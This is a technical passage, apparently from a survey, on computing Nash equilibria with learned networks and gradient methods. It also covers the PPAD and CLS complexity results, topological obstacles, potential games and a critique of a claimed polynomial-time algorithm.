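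CFR always approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other. If their choices over the whole run are independent, their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Sychrovský and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to steer CFR towards independent play. The network predicts the next regrets, and its training loss measures how far the distribution over the game's endings is from what independent players would produce. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ after $T$ rounds, the maximum regret of the average strategies is at most a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus $2M\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value.

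On three-player Leduc poker, the better of two trained versions reached a maximum regret of 0.001, against 0.004 for the best untrained method. On two-player Leduc games with tie payoffs changed so that the games were no longer zero-sum, it reached a maximum regret below 0.00001 in 96 per cent of games, against 16 per cent for the best untrained method.

Training can also end at a bad local minimum, but the method still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium whatever the network predicts. The improvement depends on the training games. A network trained on one range of variants of Shapley's game, a standard example in which learning methods cycle, found Nash equilibria on that range but not on a neighbouring one.

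### One network for many games

A neural network can also take over the whole search. It receives a game's payoffs and outputs a profile. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, train such a network $h$ by minimising the average maximum regret over $m$ training games:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m f_k\bigl(h(u^{(k)})\bigr),$$

where $u^{(k)}$ is the payoff table of game $k$ and $f_k$ is the maximum regret in that game. The training needs no solved examples, which matters because a game can have several equilibria and there is no obvious one to teach. Descent now moves the network's weights, and each step affects the output for every game.

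This sharing can remove a spurious minimum or create one. Suppose action 2 in the example game has payoff $s$ instead of 0.2 against an opponent who uses action 1. Action 2 is dominant for every positive $s$, so all these games have the same equilibrium. Suppose also that a very simple network outputs the same $a$ and $b$ for all of them, and that the loss is the sum of regrets. At the wrong corner, the slope of the average loss in either probability is $0.8-2\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average of $s$.

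If $\bar s=0.5$, the slope is negative, and descent goes to the equilibrium from every start. The game with $s=0.2$ escapes its trap because the other games' gradients outweigh its own. If $\bar s=0.3$, the slope is positive and the corner is a trap for all the games, including one with $s=0.45$, which has no spurious minimum by itself.

A network flexible enough to treat every game separately gets neither effect, because the average then splits into one independent problem per game. Real networks lie in between. In *NfgTransformer*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on all non-trivial games with two players and two actions, and the average regret approached zero. The example game is one of these games after shifting and rescaling, so sharing weights was enough to get past traps of this kind.

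### What the guarantees assume

Duan and colleagues prove that a network trained on enough games does almost as well on new games from the same source. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best network of the chosen type, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to train on

$$m\ge\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(\ln\frac2\delta+\ln N\Bigr)$$

games, where $N$ is the number of networks needed to approximate every network of that type to within $\varepsilon/6$.

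The theorem assumes that training finds the global minimum of the average regret. Duan and colleagues say that finding it is usually intractable and use stochastic gradient descent instead, so the theorem does not cover training that ends in a bad local minimum.

Even the best network may have positive regret, because equilibria can jump when payoffs change slightly, while a network of limited complexity changes its output gradually. Duan and colleagues leave open whether such a network can reach an average regret of zero. So a network that stops at an average regret of 0.03 has not necessarily failed, whereas a run on a single game that stops there has.

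### How well the networks do

Duan and colleagues trained separate networks on five types of two-player GAMUT games with 300 actions per player, generating 20,000 games per type. On new games of the same type, the average maximum regret ranged from about 0.0000003 to 0.0003, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for random strategies. However, the games within a type are very similar. In the Traveler's Dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is to request the smallest amount, so a network can do well while making little use of the payoffs.

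Games without such a pattern are a harder test. Liu and colleagues drew random games whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 and trained several networks to minimise the average maximum regret. One of these, NfgTransformer, represents each action as a list of numbers, which it revises in up to eight rounds using the action's payoffs and the current lists for the other actions. They compared it with an ordinary fully connected network and with NES, an earlier network designed to compute equilibria.

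| Game | Fully connected | NES | Best NfgTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 16 actions | 0.391 | 0.083 | 0.024 |
| 2 players, 64 actions | 0.325 | 0.164 | 0.050 |
| 3 players, 8 actions | 0.174 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| 3 players, 16 actions | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.030 |

When every player mixes equally over their actions, the maximum regret is about 0.32 in the games with 64 actions and about 0.14 in the largest three-player games. The fully connected network did no better, so its training had in effect failed. NfgTransformer got much closer to an equilibrium, but still left a gap of 0.02 to 0.05. More rounds of revision reduced the gap, which suggests that part of it comes from the size of the network. Across 22 types of GAMUT game with ten actions each, a smaller version of NfgTransformer did worst on covariant games, whose payoffs are random apart from a fixed correlation between the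 players.

An average can also hide failures. If 99 games in 100 have a regret of 0 and one has a regret of 0.5, the average is 0.005. The user can detect such a failure by computing the regret of the network's output, and can then start another method from that output. Duan and colleagues started the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method and its 1/3-approximation successor this way, and both finished sooner than from random starts.

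Garetto (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, trains the starting point together with a rule that decides which method to run and when to switch. Compared with a learned starting point followed by one fixed method, this reduced the area under the curve of regret against computation, over 200 steps on new games, by 43.8 per cent with three actions per player, 26.5 per cent with four and 32.6 per cent with five.

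### Equilibria that a symmetric network cannot find

The order of actions in a payoff table is arbitrary, so NfgTransformer and NES are equivariant, meaning that reordering the actions in the input reorders their output probabilities in the same way. Duan, Ma and Deng (2023), in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?*, prove that this property lowers the bound on the number of training games needed, and also show its drawbacks.

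In one game, two players each choose between two actions and get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two actions for both players leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the network's output must also stay unchanged. This is true only if both players choose each action with equal probability. The network can therefore output this mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 0.5 on average, but never either of the two equilibria that give each player 1.

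The loss can be larger. Duan, Ma and Deng add a third action with a payoff of $0.5+\varepsilon$ against either of the first two and $\varepsilon$ against itself, while the first two get 0 against it. Symmetry again forces equal probabilities on the first two actions, so the third action's payoff is higher than theirs by $\varepsilon$. The only exact equilibrium the network can output is therefore for both players to use the third action. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, each then gets 0.01 instead of 1. Equal mixing over the first two actions has a regret of only 0.01 and gives each player 0.5, so training towards a lower regret makes both players worse off here.

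### Two networks with separate losses

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, drop the common loss. They train separate networks for the row and column players on a stream of random games, and each network minimises only its own squared regret. In the example game, this removes the conflict that creates the wrong corner, because the row player's squared regret, $(1-a)^2(0.2+0.6b)^2$, falls as $a$ rises for every $b$.

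In simulations, the two networks together approximated a Nash equilibrium in all games, including games unlike those in training. In games with two actions per player and several equilibria, they settled on the risk-dominant one, the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. Neither network minimises the other's regret, so no single quantity has to fall during training, and a descent argument cannot guarantee convergence.

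## Why the bad stationary points recur, and the games that lack them

Changing the loss often only changes which game descent fails in. Descent on the sum of regrets fails in the example game and works in matching pennies, while descent on the difference of two regularised functions, with small penalties, works in the example game and fails in matching pennies. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect every loss that a computer can evaluate quickly to fail in some game, but that reason rests on an unproved assumption. A topological argument avoids the assumption, but it shows only that bad stationary points must exist, and these may be saddles rather than local minima.

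### What PPAD and CLS contain

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and anyone can check a proposed one by computing each player's regret. Such problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Complexity theorists therefore classify them by the argument that proves a solution exists.

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994. It contains the problems that reduce to finding the end of a path in a network where every point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. We are given a point where a path starts, so the path must end somewhere. But the network can have $2^n$ points, and the input contains only a program that computes a point's neighbours, so following the path can take exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path of this kind. In the 2000s researchers proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete,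 even with two players, so a fast method for it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

CLS (continuous local search) contains the problems that we can solve by following a continuous quantity downhill. The input is a quantity and a rule for moving from one point to the next, and a solution is a point where the rule no longer lowers the quantity by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS, an older class for local search among finitely many candidates.

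| Class | A method that solves its problems | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| PPAD | following a path to its end | an equilibrium of a two-player game |
| PLS | local search among finitely many candidates | a pure equilibrium of a network congestion game |
| CLS | gradient descent on a bounded set | a point where gradient descent on a square stops |

The last problem is hard only if $\varepsilon$ may be exponentially small. At coarser tolerances, gradient descent itself finishes in polynomial time.

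If PPAD were equal to CLS, it would lie inside PLS. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does, partly because researchers have found problems that separate PPAD from PLS when programs can query the network or the candidates but not read their description.

### If every stationary point were an equilibrium

Suppose someone had a recipe that turned every two-player game into a function $F$ of the profile with three properties:

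- A computer can evaluate $F$ and its slope in polynomial time.
- The slope changes at a bounded rate, although the bound may be exponentially large.
- Wherever some player's regret exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is a fixed polynomial in the size of the game, $F$ falls in some permitted direction at a rate of at least $\varepsilon$, which may be exponentially small.

The last property is a version of "every stationary point is an equilibrium" that makes sense on a computer with finite precision. The function $F$ does not have to be zero at the equilibria. Such a recipe would imply PPAD = CLS:

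1. Finding a profile where $F$ falls in no permitted direction at a rate of $\varepsilon$ or more is a CLS problem, by the result of Fearnley and colleagues.
2. At that profile no regret exceeds $1/r$, by the third property.
3. For a suitable polynomial $r$, finding a profile with regrets that small is already PPAD-complete.
4. Every problem in PPAD therefore reduces to one in CLS. Since CLS lies inside PPAD, the two classes are equal.

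McKelvey's function has the first two properties, so unless PPAD = CLS, it must lack the third in some games. The example game is one of them.

A loss on which gradient descent reached an equilibrium would make the two classes equal, even if the descent were extremely long. Gradient descent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps to bring the slope below $\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon=2^{-50}$ it may take about $10^{30}$ steps. If a polynomially small $\varepsilon$ were enough, gradient descent would find approximate equilibria in polynomial time, and PPAD would equal P.

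If PPAD = P, a computer could find an equilibrium $y$ quickly and use the squared distance $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ as $F$, whose only stationary point is $y$. An unconditional proof that no recipe exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ PPAD, and hence that P ≠ NP.

### Other ways of going downhill

A method need not follow the slope of its loss. The adaptive method of Chao and Etesami switches between directions, and the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method solves a linear program at every step. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) covers such methods too. It considers any rule that moves a profile $x$ to a new profile $f(x)$, together with a Liapunov function (McKelvey's term) $L$ that falls at every step until the rule reaches an equilibrium. If both $f$ and $L$ were computable in polynomial time for every game, PPAD would equal CLS.

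Their proof turns the search for an equilibrium into a local search among finitely many candidates. Each candidate is a profile $x$, written with a fixed number of digits, together with a claimed value of $L(x)$. If the claimed value is correct, the candidate moves to $f(x)$ with its value of $L$, and otherwise it stays where it is. A candidate that moves once and then stops must have moved to a profile that $f$ leaves unchanged, which is an equilibrium. The problem is therefore in PLS, and so is every other problem in PPAD.

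The proof does not use the continuity of $f$, so it also covers a deterministic method that jumps off saddles, as long as it can find each jump quickly. Therefore, unless PPAD = CLS, for every efficiently computable loss and every efficient rule for lowering it, there is a game in which the rule fails at a profile that is not an equilibrium.

No known quantity falls in every game under fictitious play, or when players follow their own gradients. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that an efficient rule of this kind also cannot reach an equilibrium from every starting point in every game, unless P = PPAD. They also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove.

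Suppose a prover may ask where an unknown convergent rule sends each of polynomially many profiles. An opponent can answer every question with a tiny step in essentially the direction of the map from Nash's existence proof, a direction the prover could have computed alone. The opponent can then describe a convergent rule that agrees with all these answers and moves straight to one equilibrium almost everywhere else. If P ≠ PPAD, the answers do not help the prover find an equilibrium, so a proof by this route is unlikely.

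*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for two-player zero-sum games with continuous actions and non-convex costs, without any assumptions about complexity classes. It considers methods that can only query the cost and its gradient at points they choose, and that must find a point where neither player can improve to first order by more than $\varepsilon$. The number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only polynomially.

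Minimising a single function to the same standard takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Therefore any loss that can be evaluated with polynomially many queries must have some points that are flat to polynomial precision but are not approximate solutions of the game. This is true even though the game is zero-sum, because the costs are not convex in each player's own variables.

### Saddles that topology forces

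The losses in the first section are zero at every equilibrium. In a game with several separate equilibria, this alone creates bad stationary points. If the equilibria were the only stationary points, gradient flow would take every starting profile to one of them. Each equilibrium is a strict local minimum, so the starting points that lead to it form an open region, meaning that all sufficiently close starting points lead there too. These regions would divide the set of profiles into two or more disjoint open sets, which is impossible because the set is connected.

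In Nash's matching game from the first section, for example, the sum of regrets has a saddle where both players choose the first action with probability 3/4, halfway between two of the game's three equilibria. The loss there is 2.75.

A game whose equilibria are all connected can also force a bad stationary point. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, use a 3×3 game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

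| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Action 1 is always a best response for both players. Working out the regrets gives a sum of

$$L=2\,(x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_3y_3),$$

which is twice the probability that play lands on one of three cells. The equilibria are the profiles that never reach these cells. The other six cells are pure equilibria, and six line segments join them into a closed ring, a hexagon in the four-dimensional set of profiles.

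Milionis and colleagues consider continuous, deterministic rules for updating the players' strategies that leave every equilibrium fixed. They call such a rule Nash convergent if some continuous function decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no rule is Nash convergent for this game, however much computing power the players have.

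The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule and a function of this kind existed. The profiles where the function is only slightly above its minimum would form a thin tube around the ring, with a hole through the middle. The rule would move every profile continuously into this tube, and paths in the tube would stay there. The tube and the whole set of profiles would then have the same number of holes, which is impossible because the set of profiles has none.

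The theorem carries over to gradient flow on a loss, with the loss as the falling function, under three conditions:

- The loss must have the same value at all equilibria in the ring. Every loss that is zero exactly at the equilibria does.
- The flow must be unique and change continuously with the starting point. This holds for McKelvey's function, whose slope has no jumps, and also for the sum of regrets, because its kinks come from a convex term.
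- Each run must be deterministic. Random restarts fall outside the theorem, and Milionis and colleagues point out that jumping to random profiles eventually finds an approximate equilibrium, although it can take exponentially long.

Under these conditions every loss for this game has a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. Adding variables to a loss does not avoid this if the enlarged set is still bounded and convex and each equilibrium fixes the values of the extra variables, because the zeros still form a ring in a set without holes.

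The sum of regrets has exactly one bad stationary point, where both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and the loss is 2/3. It is a saddle: the loss falls in two independent directions and rises in two others. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Milionis and colleagues show that this pattern is general for the game. If the equilibria attract everything near them, what remains is equivalent, by their topological measure, to an unstable point with two outgoing directions.

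Gradient flow on the sum of regrets ends at the saddle only if it starts with $x_1=y_2$, $x_2=y_1$ and $x_3=y_3$. These starting points form a two-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional set of strategy profiles, so a random start almost surely reaches an equilibrium. The theorem rules out convergence from every starting point, but it does not explain strict local minima like the one in the example game.

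### Why most games escape, and the distance function

The ring exists only because of ties between payoffs. A two-player game is non-degenerate if a strategy that uses $k$ actions never has more than $k$ best responses. In the 3×3 game, all three row actions are best responses to column action 2, so the game is degenerate. Small random changes to the payoffs almost always remove such ties, and a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, all of them isolated.

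For these games Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that always converges. Pick one equilibrium $y$ and move every profile straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the sum of regrets. The players then stand still at the other equilibria, and the squared distance

$$V(x)=\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

falls everywhere else. In the example game, the distance function is $2\,[(1-a)^2+(1-b)^2]$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of action 2. The difference of two regularised functions was a multiple of this, which is why it worked so well there.

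The earlier argument about several equilibria does not apply to the distance function, which is positive at every equilibrium except $y$. In the 3×3 game, the distance function cannot serve as the falling function of a Nash-convergent rule, because its value varies around the ring. But $y$ is still its only stationary point there, since squared distance has no bad stationary points in any game. So topology does not force bad stationary points on a function that is allowed to favour one equilibrium over the others.

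The obstacle is computing the slope of $V$. At any profile $x$ the slope is $2(x-y)$, so evaluating it once gives the equilibrium $y$. Biggar and colleagues prove that the direction of the slope is enough, because the line through $x$ in that direction contains an equilibrium, and a computer can find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time. An efficient way to compute the direction would therefore imply P = PPAD.

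The line search is simple for symmetric games, and any two-player game can be converted into a symmetric one. If the row player's payoff matrix is $A$, both players using strategy $x$ is an equilibrium when $(Ax)_i\le x^\top Ax$ for every action $i$. On a line, $x$ depends on one number $\lambda$, so each condition is a quadratic inequality in $\lambda$, and sorting the roots of the quadratics shows where all the conditions hold. In the example game, the mixed strategies $(1-t,t)$ already form a line. The condition for action 2 is $0.2+0.6t\le t(0.2+0.6t)$, which holds between 0 and 1 only at $t=1$.

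Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule that treats the equilibria more evenly, by dividing the set of profiles into an odd number of pieces, one for each equilibrium. Computing this rule efficiently would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with one-sided error. The rule's direction at a random profile points at the equilibrium if there is only one, and almost surely points at none of them if there are several. Computing one direction would therefore be enough to decide whether the game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard.

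The topological problem remains even for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ε-equilibria of the 3×3 game surround a hole for every ε up to at least 0.09. Milionis and colleagues use this result to extend their theorem to a region of games around this one, most of them non-degenerate. The extension covers rules that stop at every ε-equilibrium, for a small enough ε. The saddle of the sum of regrets also persists under small payoff changes, because it lies away from any kink and curves up or down in every principal direction.

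### Potential games

In zero-sum games the sum of regrets is convex, so it has no bad stationary points. The n-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition rules out false zeros, but the joint project showed that it does not rule out spurious minima. In potential games, another function can be used instead of the regrets.

A potential game has a potential function $W$ of the strategy profile that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The slope of $W$ in a player's probabilities is therefore that player's own payoff gradient. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when $W$ has no upward slope in any permitted direction, since that is when no player can gain by shifting probability. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, give a short proof of this for games in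 which each player has two actions and pairs of players share payoffs.

The example game has a potential:

$$W(a,b)=0.2(a+b)+0.6ab.$$

Gradient ascent on it is the same as each player following their own gradient, which leads to the equilibrium from every starting point, as shown in the first section.

The potential differs from the players' total payoff, which is $0.2(a+b)+1.2ab$ here. Climbing the total payoff failed in the prisoner's dilemma from the section on stochastic games, but climbing the potential leads to the equilibrium.

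The maximum of $W$ is not known beforehand, and $W$ can differ between equilibria, so its value does not show whether a run has found one, and the user has to compute the regrets. Topology may still force $W$ to have saddles, but these are equilibria. For example, if two players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and they play their first action with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then $W=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$ has a saddle at the mixed equilibrium $a=b=1/2$.

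Congestion games are the best-known potential games. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads of a route, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. If a road costs each of its $k$ users $\alpha k$, the sum of $\alpha(1+2+\dots+k)$ over all roads is a potential for the costs, because a driver who joins a road raises this sum by exactly their own cost on that road.

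Approximate equilibria of potential games are easy to find. If a player's regret exceeds ε, switching that player to a best response raises $W$ by more than ε, so the number of switches is at most the range of $W$ divided by ε. For example, if each of 100 players shares a payoff between 0 and 1 with every other player, there are 4,950 pairs, and at most 495,000 switches bring every regret to 0.01 or less. In general two-player games, finding a strategy profile with polynomially small regret is already PPAD-complete.

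Finding an exact equilibrium requires exponentially small ε. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding an exact mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. Their construction needs payoffs that depend on five players at once. Anagnostides and colleagues proved the same for two much simpler classes: games in which each player has two actions and pairs of players share payoffs, and traffic networks in which each road's delay is proportional to its number of users.

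The main difficulty was that the potential of a pairwise game contains products of different variables but no squares. Such a function always has a global optimum where every probability is 0 or 1, while a general quadratic function, the known hard case, may have no stationary point of that kind. The proof replaces each square $z^2$ with a product of two copies of $z$ and adds control variables. If some control variable ends strictly between 0 and 1, its two copies of $z$ must be equal, and these copies give a solution of the original problem. If all the control variables end at 0 or 1, they solve a discrete local search problem, which also gives a solution of the original problem.

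A polynomial-time method for CLS-complete problems would, surprisingly, let us take any instance of a PPAD-complete problem and any instance of a PLS-complete problem and always solve at least one of them, although we could not choose which. Reaching an exact stationary point in a potential game therefore probably takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, even though these games have no bad stationary points when we use $W$.

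Finding an equilibrium can also be CLS-complete when the players' interests differ, as in a game between a team with a common payoff and a single opponent. Requiring a symmetric equilibrium can make an easy problem hard. If two players always receive the same payoff, the largest entry in the payoff table is an equilibrium, but when the game is symmetric, finding an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is CLS-complete.

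### A claim that PPAD is easy

In *Geometric Structure and Polynomial-Time Algorithm of Game Equilibria*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) claim to find an ε-equilibrium of any game, including stochastic games, in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. Since finding such an approximation is PPAD-complete, they conclude that PPAD = FP, where FP is the class of search problems solvable in polynomial time.

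Sun and colleagues minimise regret by local optimisation and add a condition to exclude bad points. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability of action $a$, and let $r_a$ be $v$ minus the payoff of action $a$, where $v$ is a number at least as large as the player's best payoff. An interior-point method keeps each product $\pi_ar_a$ equal to a positive number $\mu_a$ and lowers these numbers towards zero. Sun and colleagues call a point "primal-dual unbiased" if the strategy calculated from the ratios $\mu_a/r_a$ is the player's actual strategy. They prove that the unbiased local optima of the regret problem are exactly the equilibria.

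This condition excludes the wrong corner of the example game, where each player uses action 1 with probability 1 and $r_1$ is at least 0.2, so the product cannot be zero. But when every $\mu_a$ is zero, the condition only requires each action in use to be a best response. This is Nash's definition of an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching a point that satisfies it.

For a given profile, the smallest possible $\mu_a$ is $\pi_a$ times the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best payoff. These numbers add up to the player's regret, so they are all zero exactly when the regret is zero. Along the diagonal of the example game, their sum therefore still peaks at the saddle $a=b=1/3$. The saddle is what Sun and colleagues call a singular point, where a small change in $\mu$ does not determine a small change in the profile.

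They avoid these points by raising $\mu$ without moving the profile, which is always possible but undoes some of the reduction in $\mu$. A polynomial time bound therefore requires a proof that the net reduction is large enough in every game. The local properties they describe, such as an invertible derivative away from singular points, guarantee that a small step exists but not that it is long enough.

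No theorem contradicts the claim, because the hardness results are conditional. But if the claim were true, a standard cryptographic assumption would have to be false, namely that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its workings are hidden. Fearnley and colleagues point out that this assumption implies that CLS is hard, and CLS lies inside PPAD.

The experimental evidence is weak by comparison. The method converged on all 2,000 randomly generated games, but hardness concerns the worst case, and random games are often easy. Games that encode hard path-following problems would be a much stronger test, because solving one would also reveal the end of the path. Work from 2026, including that of Biggar and colleagues, still treats P = PPAD as open but unlikely.
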